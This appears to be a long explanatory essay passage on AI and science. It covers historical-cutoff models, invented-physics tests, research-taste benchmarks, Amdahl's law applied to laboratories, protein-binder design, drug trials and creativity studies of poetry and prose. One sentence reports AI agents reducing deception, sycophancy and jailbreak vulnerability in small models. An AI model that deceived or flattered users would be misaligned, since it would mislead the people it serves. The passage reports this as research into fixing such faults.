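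Talkie, one of the largest such models, learned from 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That limits what the test can show, because the original ChatGPT could not have solved the open problems of 2026 either. Reinforcement learning on old physics and mathematics problems might make such a model more capable without more text.

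Old text is also hard for a model to learn from. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The models talkie and TypewriterLM also learned mostly or entirely from English, whereas Einstein published his main papers in German.

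Later knowledge still gets into the training text. A catalogue may give the wrong date for a document, or a modern editor may have added a preface or footnotes to an old book. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but talkie's answers still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and showed knowledge of the United Nations. If just one token in a million came from a later document, talkie would have been trained on about 260,000 tokens of later text, roughly as much as two long books, and a single page on curved spacetime could invalidate the 1911 test.

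Leaks of later text into a model's training data are hard to rule out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a set of questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A model that correctly answers questions about events after its cutoff has probably read later text, but failing to answer them doesn't show that it hasn't, since a weak model may have read later text and be unable to recall it.

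Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the test with models trained on text from before 1900. His project, Machina Mirabilis, used small models to see whether they would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. One of them, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, has 3.29 billion parameters. According to its documentation, the standard version had learned from some text written after 1900.

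Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift and descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to Science and Technology Daily, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. It mostly failed, often just imitating the phrasing of old physics texts.

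A reader who knows what Einstein concluded can easily give the model too much credit for an answer like the one about pulses. The reader will spot one promising sentence among hundreds of bad ones, which is a selection the model should have made itself. In a fair test, the model would have to choose one of its ideas and derive something from it before anyone compared its work with Einstein's.

If researchers could exclude leaks, a single pass would refute Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of the jump. Researchers could conclude much less from a failure. A model this small may also be unable to solve an ordinary mechanics problem from 1900, so they would need to check that first. They would also need a comparison like the one Levine and colleagues made with a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained with the same amount of computing but on web pages. On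 average, talkie did worse than its twin even on questions that made sense in 1930, so the old training text would account for part of any failure.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual terminology, which avoids the need for historical models. Researchers can give these puzzles to the strongest models, but a model trained on accounts of a discovery may still recognise it.

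### Worlds with invented laws

Another way to prevent a model from remembering the answer is to make up the physics.

Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model of orbits several simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws, and hoped it would find the law of gravity. Instead, Science and Technology Daily reports, it produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. Newton explained every system with one law. It implies, for example, that a planet as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun takes a year to orbit a star of the Sun's mass, but half a year if the star is four times as heavy. A model with a separate law for each system can't predict how a new star's planets will move. But this was a specialised model of orbits, so its failure doesn't show what a leading language model could do.

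Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested the language models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on imaginary worlds with different physical laws. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as you stop pushing it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and "Decay World" has invented laws in four areas of physics.

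Each model received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. It had to find rules that explained them, restate the rules so that someone else could apply them, use the rules to predict quantities in new situations, and look for mistakes in its own work. Each stage took place in a fresh session, where the model saw only its earlier written answers. Two language models graded the results, and a person decided the grade when the two disagreed too much.

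The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. A run counted as a pass only if the model succeeded at every required stage, which lowers the pass rate. A model with a 74% chance of passing each of three stages has only about a 40% chance of passing all three.

In Decay World, the models almost always predicted the right direction of a change, but they often got its size wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. A model could make the same mistake in the world where force equals mass times velocity. If you push an object steadily from rest for ten seconds instead of five, it goes twice as far in that world and four times as far in ours. A model that answers "four times" is right that the object goes further, but it has used the wrong physics. People tend to make the opposite mistake, and physics teachers have long known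 that students who have learned Newton's laws go back to thinking that a moving object needs a continuing push.

Slipping back into the old theory is a serious weakness in a theorist, who can't properly test a new theory while calculating with the old one. The models were also poor at checking their own work. When a run contained an error, the model's review reported no error at least two-thirds of the time.

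Shalyt and colleagues suggest another use for invented worlds. If AI could find simple theories in them but not in our own world, part of the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to find.

### Ruling out the obvious answer

In a test published in August, Shi and colleagues examined whether a model can abandon its default answer. Each puzzle describes part of a structure, which the model has to complete. In the smallest puzzle, a path runs from a start, through a hidden middle stage, to an end. The simplest completion puts a single object in the middle.

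The full puzzle also requires an operation on the middle stage that moves something, restores everything when performed twice, and never moves the object that the path reaches. One object is too few because it has to stay put, and two are too few because the second would have nothing to swap with. The puzzle allows at most three, so the answer must be three. To solve it, a model has to propose two objects that appear nowhere in the data. Guessing at random would work 12% of the time here, but less than once in a billion tries on the hardest puzzle.

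Shi and colleagues ran fourteen models with and without the extra requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the default completion in 106 of 108 attempts without the requirements, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 attempts with them. Overall, the fourteen models gave the excluded default once in 13,300 answers.

That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can avoid the default and still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answered without writing out any reasoning first, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. Some other failures occurred because the models ran out of space, which is worth checking before reporting that AI can't do something. Raising the limit on four models' answers from 12,000 tokens to 18,000 increased the number of correct answers from 177 to 353 out of 432.

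The results are strong evidence against the idea that a language model must give the most familiar answer. But the researchers supplied the requirements and the form of the answer. This is as if someone had given Einstein the equivalence principle and asked him which theory of gravity satisfied it.

### Judging proposals before the results are in

Researchers have to judge which ideas deserve their time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this research taste with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that the researchers said they held strongly, and estimated that experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time.

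Even 60% is barely better than guessing. Tossing a coin for each pair would match at least 55 of the 92 preferences about 4% of the time. As of August 2026, there was little sign that AI's rapid progress in mathematics had carried over to this task.

The test measures whether a model agrees with experts, not whether the proposals worked. A model that had better judgment than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the judges in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

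*TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, used citations instead of expert opinion. It asked models which of two papers would gather citations faster, and they did badly at this too. But *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous.

### When trying everything beats taste

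AI did much better at safety research when it could test its ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattering users, and vulnerability to prompts that get round safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured how much each fault decreased. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

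This doesn't contradict the TASTE result, because the automated researchers had a score to test their ideas against. Suppose an expert has much better taste than an AI, so that 30% of the expert's ideas work and only 5% of the AI's do. If the expert has time to try three ideas and the AI can try 60, the expert has a 66% chance of finding at least one that works and the AI has a 95% chance. If each idea took a year to test and each side could try only one, the expert would be six times as likely to succeed.

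AI can therefore make up for poor taste where it can easily run many trials and the score measures the right thing. Much research on software and AI models meets these conditions, but work on new theories doesn't because, as Klainerman argues, nobody knows how to score them.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, a 2025 study by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, shows why ideas need to be tried as well as judged on paper. In earlier work, expert reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For the new study, Si and his colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources, assigned at random. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper, which reviewers rated without knowing whether the idea came from the model or a person.

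Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, which eliminated the AI's lead. On many measures, the human ideas then scored higher. The AI's ideas came from a 2024 model, so the comparison may no longer hold. But the result is a reason for caution about any test that judges only proposals, including TASTE, because even experts rated the AI's proposals too highly.

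### Choosing the big questions

In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how people and AI choose the questions a whole field should pursue. For each of five fields, six language models each proposed 100 breakthroughs of 2025 and 100 big questions for 2026. Several rounds of voting cut each list of 600 to 30. Ten professors and thirty AI agents playing professors then cast ten votes each.

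In the field of AI, the distance between the professors' votes and the agents' votes was 0.209 for past breakthroughs and 0.352 for future questions, where 0 means identical voting patterns. With so few voters, chance alone could produce a distance of about 0.2 between two groups with the same weak preferences. The agents therefore matched the professors on breakthroughs about as closely as this method could detect, but probably differed from them on questions. For example, the professors gave seven votes to a question about common standards for evaluating AI, and the agents gave it none.

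The agents weren't necessarily wrong, since nobody yet knows which questions will matter. The bigger limitation is that the models drew up the questions from popular keywords, highly cited papers and emerging trends. The winning question was how AI could keep learning as its surroundings change, which researchers had been asking for decades. A list made this way can rank the questions a field is already asking, but it will probably miss one that nobody has thought of.

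### Results that would settle the matter

The most convincing evidence would be a successful theory that an AI proposed and chose to pursue, without a person supplying the question or the guiding principle. A dated record would show every theory the system had considered and which one it chose. Experiments would then have to confirm a prediction that contradicted the old theory. In mathematics, the equivalent would be a new concept that other people began using on problems it wasn't designed for. One clear case would refute the claim that AI can't originate theories, but showing that AI does it better than the best people would take several cases from a known number of attempts.

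Such a case could take decades to appear. Researchers could learn sooner by having the best AI systems compete with leading physicists in invented worlds whose laws require a concept that ordinary physics lacks. Each side would choose its own experiments within a fixed budget, commit to one theory, and then predict what would happen in situations it had not seen. Because the worlds would be new, the models couldn't recall the answer, and the physicists' results would show how hard the task was. If AI kept losing while it improved at other tasks, doubters would have much better evidence for their view.

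To find out whether AI or experts choose better questions about the real world, a funder could run a larger version of the study by Si and colleagues. AI systems and expert panels would each choose projects, and research teams would carry them out without knowing who chose them. If 10% of the experts' projects and 20% of the AI's produced an important result within five years, 100 projects from each would give 10 successes against 20, a difference that luck could just barely explain. With 300 projects from each, luck would be a poor explanation.

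## Whether experiments limit AI in the natural sciences

Even an AI that always chose the right experiment would often have to wait for the result. Cells take days to grow, a telescope can point at only one part of the sky at a time, and a trial that follows patients for two years can't finish sooner. Some people therefore expect biology, chemistry, medicine and most of physics to speed up only modestly, however well AI reasons. The mathematical results of 2026 are only weak evidence against this view, because it is about how fast these sciences advance.

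### The weak-link argument

The argument rests on a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

A 100-week project might consist of 60 weeks of reading, planning, programming and analysis and 40 weeks of experiments. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 40.6 weeks, which is about 2.5 times faster. An AI that did the same work instantly would save only another 0.6 weeks.

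| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

By this formula, AI could greatly speed up mathematics because almost all of the work happens in the head or on a computer. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up 90% of the bottleneck in mathematics, which would allow about ten times the usual progress.

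*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Jones calls the slow tasks weak links, and notes that computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites his estimate that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same answer when f is one third and s is infinite. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the transition. According to Agrawal and colleagues, growth accelerates in that model, but output is only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% after 40.

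Jones doesn't doubt the technology. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes his view that AI will likely be "the most transformative technology of the modern era."

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to its full effects into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation, and sees speed limits at every stage. In their newsletter of the same name, he and Kapoor argue that many of these limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In science, the equivalent limits come from ethics committees, drug regulators and the panels that allocate time on large instruments.

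Narayanan and Kapoor add that neither a new AI breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's confidence in their view. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence from outside the computer can test the view. If laboratories and clinics began to produce confirmed results several times faster, that would be strong evidence against it.

### Faster thinking and better experiments

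Amdahl's law treats the number of experiments as fixed, but a better scientist would need fewer. If AI chose experiments so well that the 100-week project needed only a quarter as many, the 40 weeks of laboratory work would shrink to 10. The whole project would take 10.6 weeks, which is more than nine times faster.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies on this kind of gain when he predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* quotes his reply to the objection about experiments, that people wrongly picture AI as a tool for analysing data. Amodei means an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including directing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things. His 2024 essay uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example. Biologists had noticed the underlying bacterial system in the 1980s but took about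 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, and much of that delay was due to the lack of an idea.

His prediction is still demanding, because a tenfold speed-up requires all the remaining laboratory work to fit into a tenth of the time the whole project takes now, even if the thinking takes no time.

Agrawal and colleagues instead treat a research team's productivity as the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out, so doubling any one term doubles the total. Both models can be right, because the durations of successive stages add up while their success rates multiply. A laboratory that tests 100 compounds a year and finds two good ones would find four, with no extra tests, if AI doubled the share of good compounds among those tested. How far the weak-link argument holds therefore depends on how much AI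 improves the choice of what to test.

### What AlphaFold replaced

AlphaFold, a specialised neural network from DeepMind, is the best-known case of AI doing the work of slow experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. In 2020, AlphaFold's second version predicted many shapes with about the accuracy of experiments. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for some 200 million proteins.

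Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis describing this as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure is right if each of the 200 million proteins would have taken five years. But nobody would have spent five years on most of them, so it is a poor measure of how much biology sped up.

AlphaFold is better than any human at predicting protein structures, since nobody can work out the shape of a typical protein by thinking about its sequence. It spared biologists much routine work and helped them interpret their own measurements. But it had to learn from roughly 170,000 experimental structures, which had taken half a century to collect. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data and found that even very confident ones could be wrong in places, so they recommended treating them as hypotheses. Knowing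 a protein's shape is also not enough to determine whether blocking that protein would help a patient.

### Designing new proteins

By 2026, general-purpose language models could also help design proteins that don't exist in nature. The usual test is to make a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) reported that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran whole design campaigns in 24 to 48 hours. The models chose where on each target the designed proteins should bind, installed open-source design programs, and ranked 30 designs per target. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported a test in which GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code. Outside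 firms made and tested the designs in both cases.

| | Claude, August 2026 | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with at least one binder | 14 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Designs that bound | 354 of 1,320 (27%) | 35 of 322 (10.9%) |
| What specialised models did | Generated and scored the designs | Supplied amino-acid sequences and screened candidates |

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that RFdiffusion, a specialised program, scored 19% in its original paper. GPT-6.2 scored lower, but its test was different and harder, so the scores don't show that it is the weaker model. It did much better when it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies. Of 182 new sequences, 128 bound, though in that test it started from proteins that already worked.

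The best comparison with other designers involves RBX1, a protein that was the target of an open competition. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 (31%) bound to the protein, compared with 9 of the 245 competition designs (4%). Claude's tightest binder also bound about eleven times more strongly than the winning entry when a laboratory measured them side by side. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two firms that tested the designs, concluded that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. The company worked with Anthropic on the project but didn't know which model had produced which design. Claude also had a 16,000-word prompt describing how an expert runs a campaign, so it was partly following someone else's method.

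Protein design is good evidence for Amodei's reply. Shanehsazzadeh writes that early campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders. If each design has an independent 27% chance of binding, testing ten gives a 96% chance of finding at least one binder. Most of that improvement came from specialised programs that predate these language models. Some targets also remain hard, including a bacterial protein called MBP, which none of Claude's designs bound to.

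But testing hasn't become much faster. It still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. If design takes two days and testing takes four weeks, instant design would shorten each round by only about 7%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, adds that a protein that binds its target is still far from being a working drug.

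### Laboratories that run themselves

Another way to shorten the slow part is to let AI run the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 proposed experiments, an automated laboratory carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The aim was to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells, and the project cut the cost by 40%.

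OpenAI's Joy Jiao told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because answers are hard both to produce and to check. The team made checking easier by producing a jellyfish protein that glows green, so a brighter glow meant that a mixture had worked. Most biological questions have no such check. The Decoder reports that when the team tried twelve other proteins, a standard method could detect only six. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

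In an earlier project by OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. That gain is relative to the starting procedure, so it doesn't show that the best molecular biologists would have done worse.

Automation can also produce mistakes quickly. In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and analyse powders, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reviewed the data and argued that the lab had made no new materials, and that the mistake arose partly because its software had misread the X-ray measurements. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where people can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments. They help less in fields that depend on expeditions, rare events or a few huge facilities.

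### Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist, announced in 2025, works on hypotheses instead of procedures. Several language-model agents propose biomedical ideas, criticise them and rank them. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite its laboratory-confirmed predictions as one reason people still dispute Zahavy's claim that language models can't make Einstein's jump.

A Stanford group led by Gary Peltz asked Co-Scientist for ways to treat scarring of the liver. It proposed three kinds of target, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top answer matched an unpublished finding that had taken his team years. But the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023, so the system had less to work out than it first seemed.

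These results show that the system can have good ideas, but not how often, because experts chose which proposals received laboratory time, as DeBardeleben notes. If experts pick five ideas out of a hundred and three turn out to be right, some of the credit belongs to the experts.

### Predicting results instead of waiting for them

Scientists could skip many experiments if AI could predict the results. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using 4,760 advances from eight disciplines published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models to predict what would happen after the models' training data ended.

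The best of the six models, GPT-5.4, chose the right approach from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a stated result would appear by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, and no model did better than 53%, which is below the 57% that always answering "no" would have scored.

One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of compound made morphine and fentanyl better painkillers in mice without worsening their effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that they would not, because such a specific finding seemed unlikely, but researchers had found exactly that. The question was then changed to describe a false result, and the model predicted that researchers would find it.

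The test probably makes the models look somewhat worse at forecasting than they are. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even for results published before its training data ended, which it could have read about. Its score may partly reflect how obscure the results were or how the questions were worded. The models also tended to predict advances too late, by nine and a half months on average for GPT-5.4. But the test included only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so any guess after that date counted as too late.

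An older study found that AI was already better than specialists at a narrower version of the task. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a paper's summary, one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. AI therefore seems good at choosing between a few outcomes that someone has written down. That could help a laboratory decide which experiments to run first, but it can't yet replace them.

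### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI can speed up the early stages of drug development, but clinical trials still take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, to act on it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, ending in early 2021, but results from a mid-stage trial arrived only in late 2024. In that trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. This is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients.

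Dubach writes in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* that at least 75 AI-discovered drugs have entered trials, and that 80 to 90% succeed in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with a traditional 40%. These figures match a 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, except that they gave the traditional range as 40 to 65%. Of the ten drugs in their analysis that had finished Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, only four had succeeded, about the usual rate. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet at predicting which ones will cure people.

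Since then, at least one drug has gone further. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, succeeded in two large Phase III trials in late 2025. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations of molecules as well as machine learning, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it counts as AI-designed.

Better Phase I results would still be useful. If 50% of drugs pass Phase I, 30% of those pass Phase II and 60% of those pass Phase III, then 9% pass all three. Raising the Phase I rate to 85% would raise the total to about 15%, so the same number of candidates would yield 70% more drugs, though no drug would reach patients sooner.

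Amodei argues that trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many. Smaller trials would be much cheaper and quicker to fill. Hassabis has suggested that AI could cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. If he's right, doctors would still have to follow patients long enough to see whether they got better.

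### The growing backlog

Scientists' own reports fit the idea that the bottleneck is moving to testing. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

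For someone who works 50 hours a week, saving seven hours on the same tasks is a speed-up of about 16%, far less than tenfold. However, people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them.

Science can speed up even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that has ten ideas a month and tests eight adds two to its backlog. If AI lets it have 30 and test 16, it adds 14 a month while testing twice as many ideas as before. The survey suggests that AI has helped more with having ideas than with testing them, as the weak-link argument predicts, but it can't show how much testing has improved.

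### Where AI leads and where it has to wait

AI's lead is clearest in predicting the shapes of proteins. In designing binders, it is at least as good as good specialists and probably better than most of them. Most of the remaining delay comes from making and measuring the designs. AI has no comparable lead in explaining how cells or diseases work, where a wrong idea can go undetected until someone runs a long experiment.

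In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast predicted the weather better than the leading conventional system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Forecasting suits AI because forecasters can check every prediction within days, but GraphCast still relied on about 40 years of past weather data for training, and its forecasts start from fresh observations.

Chemistry and materials science are more mixed. AI can propose far more substances than anyone could make, and a well-tested simulation can rule out many of them. Someone still has to make the rest and confirm what they are, as the dispute over the A-Lab showed.

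In physics, how much experiments limit AI depends on how much a question needs new measurements. Theorists can often check an answer on paper. Walker recounts that in February 2026, GPT-5.2 spotted a pattern in the interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had studied these interactions for 40 years. AI can also help design experiments. Dharna and colleagues mention an algorithm that proposed quantum optics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. Those experiments fit on a laboratory table, but a new particle accelerator takes decades to plan and build, and the data from a star's explosion are lost if no telescope recorded it.

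Experiments will probably delay AI's progress longest in medicine. AI could make drugs more likely to work and trials easier to run, but a treatment meant to prevent dementia 20 years from now is hard to test in only two years. Researchers could use an early sign of the disease, such as a protein in the blood, instead of waiting for symptoms. But they would first need to have followed enough people for long enough to know that the sign predicts dementia and that changing it helps.

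## How AI compares with the best writers, musicians and artists

Writing a novel requires no laboratory, so slow experiments can't hold AI back in the arts as they do in medicine. The difficulty is judging whether the novel is good, which also makes it hard to compare AI with human artists. Most researchers who make this comparison have measured something easier, such as scores on a creativity test or which of two short passages readers prefer.

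Those measurements mostly concern typical work, and a system can beat people on typical work while falling far short of their best. Suppose critics score many stories. The human stories average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The AI stories average 5.5 but vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the AI story will score higher in about 62% of random pairs of one human and one AI story. But the best of 1,000 human stories will score about 9.9, and the best of 1,000 AI stories only about 7.1.

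### Naming ten unrelated words

The largest comparison of this kind is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026). It tested language models and 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, a word game that asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. Jay Olson, who devised the test, says in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that an average person might write "cat, dog, hamster" and a highly creative one "galaxy, velvet, hurricane".

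To score a list, a program represents each word as a long row of numbers, based on which other words tend to appear near it. The distance between two words is then

100 × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between their rows of numbers. The score is the average distance over the 21 pairs among the first seven valid words.

Each model took the test 500 times. GPT-4 beat the human average, and at its most random setting its average score was higher than 72% of people's scores. The researchers then tested other models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people, and they fell further behind the top quarter and the top tenth.

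Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the groups. They picked the top people by their scores on this same test, rather than for having written anything good, and compared them with each model's average over all its attempts. On a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than about 79% of all scores, and the average of the top tenth is higher than about 96%. A model could therefore score higher than three quarters of all people and still fall below the average of the top half. Some people in the top groups were also lucky and would score lower if they took the test again.

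The models are also old. Even the newest came out a year and a half before December 2026. Larger models might not do much better, though. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models with up to 2.4 trillion parameters and found that scores rose with size, but by less and less. A model's settings also matter a good deal. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people when it always chose its most likely next word.

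The more serious problem is that the score can reward random word choice. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) measured the distances with a newer method and found that no family of models beat a program that drew nouns at random. It then required the words to relate to a cue, such as "unity", to make it harder to score well by chance. Smaller models often did best on this version, while more advanced ones chose less varied words that were closer to the cue.

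Psychologists use the original test because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other creativity tests. That correlation needn't hold for a machine, which could do well on this test and badly on the others. Poets also have to make a poem from the words they think of.

### Poems without names

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared ChatGPT 3.5 with ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They asked it for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five it produced. Each of 1,634 people read five real poems and five imitations and tried to tell them apart. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

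In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems for 14 qualities. The AI's poems scored about a point higher than the human poems for overall quality on a seven-point scale. They also scored higher on every other quality except originality, where there was no clear difference. Porter and Machery think the AI's poems scored higher because they were easier to understand. Most of the readers knew little about poetry, and 90% read it a few times a year at most. Some mistook difficult human poems for nonsense written by AI.

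The computer scientist Ernest Davis read all fifty imitations and reports in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) that he found almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase. One "Ginsberg" poem praises art as a beacon of hope "That helps us to cope and to cope." One "Chaucer" poem was the real opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49 poems, 42 consisted of four-line stanzas. Davis showed that a simple rule about stanzas and rhymes sorts about 88% of the human and AI poems correctly, so the readers could probably have learned to tell them apart in a few minutes.

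Inexperienced readers were unreliable judges of poetry long before AI. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which students commented on 13 poems without knowing who wrote them. Many praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, and a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received. Davis accepts that someone may reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem, but he thinks it is close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem he examined is better than ChatGPT's imitation. If he's right, the study measured how easily people enjoy a poem, which is less relevant to whether AI can match the best writers.

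### Prose and expert readers

The same year, Guillermo Marco and colleagues tested GPT-4 against a writer closer to the top of the profession, the award-winning Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Pron and GPT-4 each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, then each wrote a short synopsis for all 60. Literary critics and scholars judged Pron's synopses clearly better. The study tested only one writer, and developers have since greatly improved on GPT-4, but few other studies have used a writer of his standing.

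*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used less eminent writers and many more judges. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 major authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models received the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and details of what should happen in the scene. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

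For a second round, the researchers chose 30 of the authors, all living, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's complete works. The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI passage. The figures for prompted AI were converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted AI, closer to the style | Prompted AI, better written | Specially trained AI, closer to the style | Specially trained AI, better written |
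|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The extra training changed the experts' verdict, apparently by removing habits they disliked, such as clichés. A leading detection program classified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. The median cost of training one of these models and using it to produce a novel's worth of raw text was $81.

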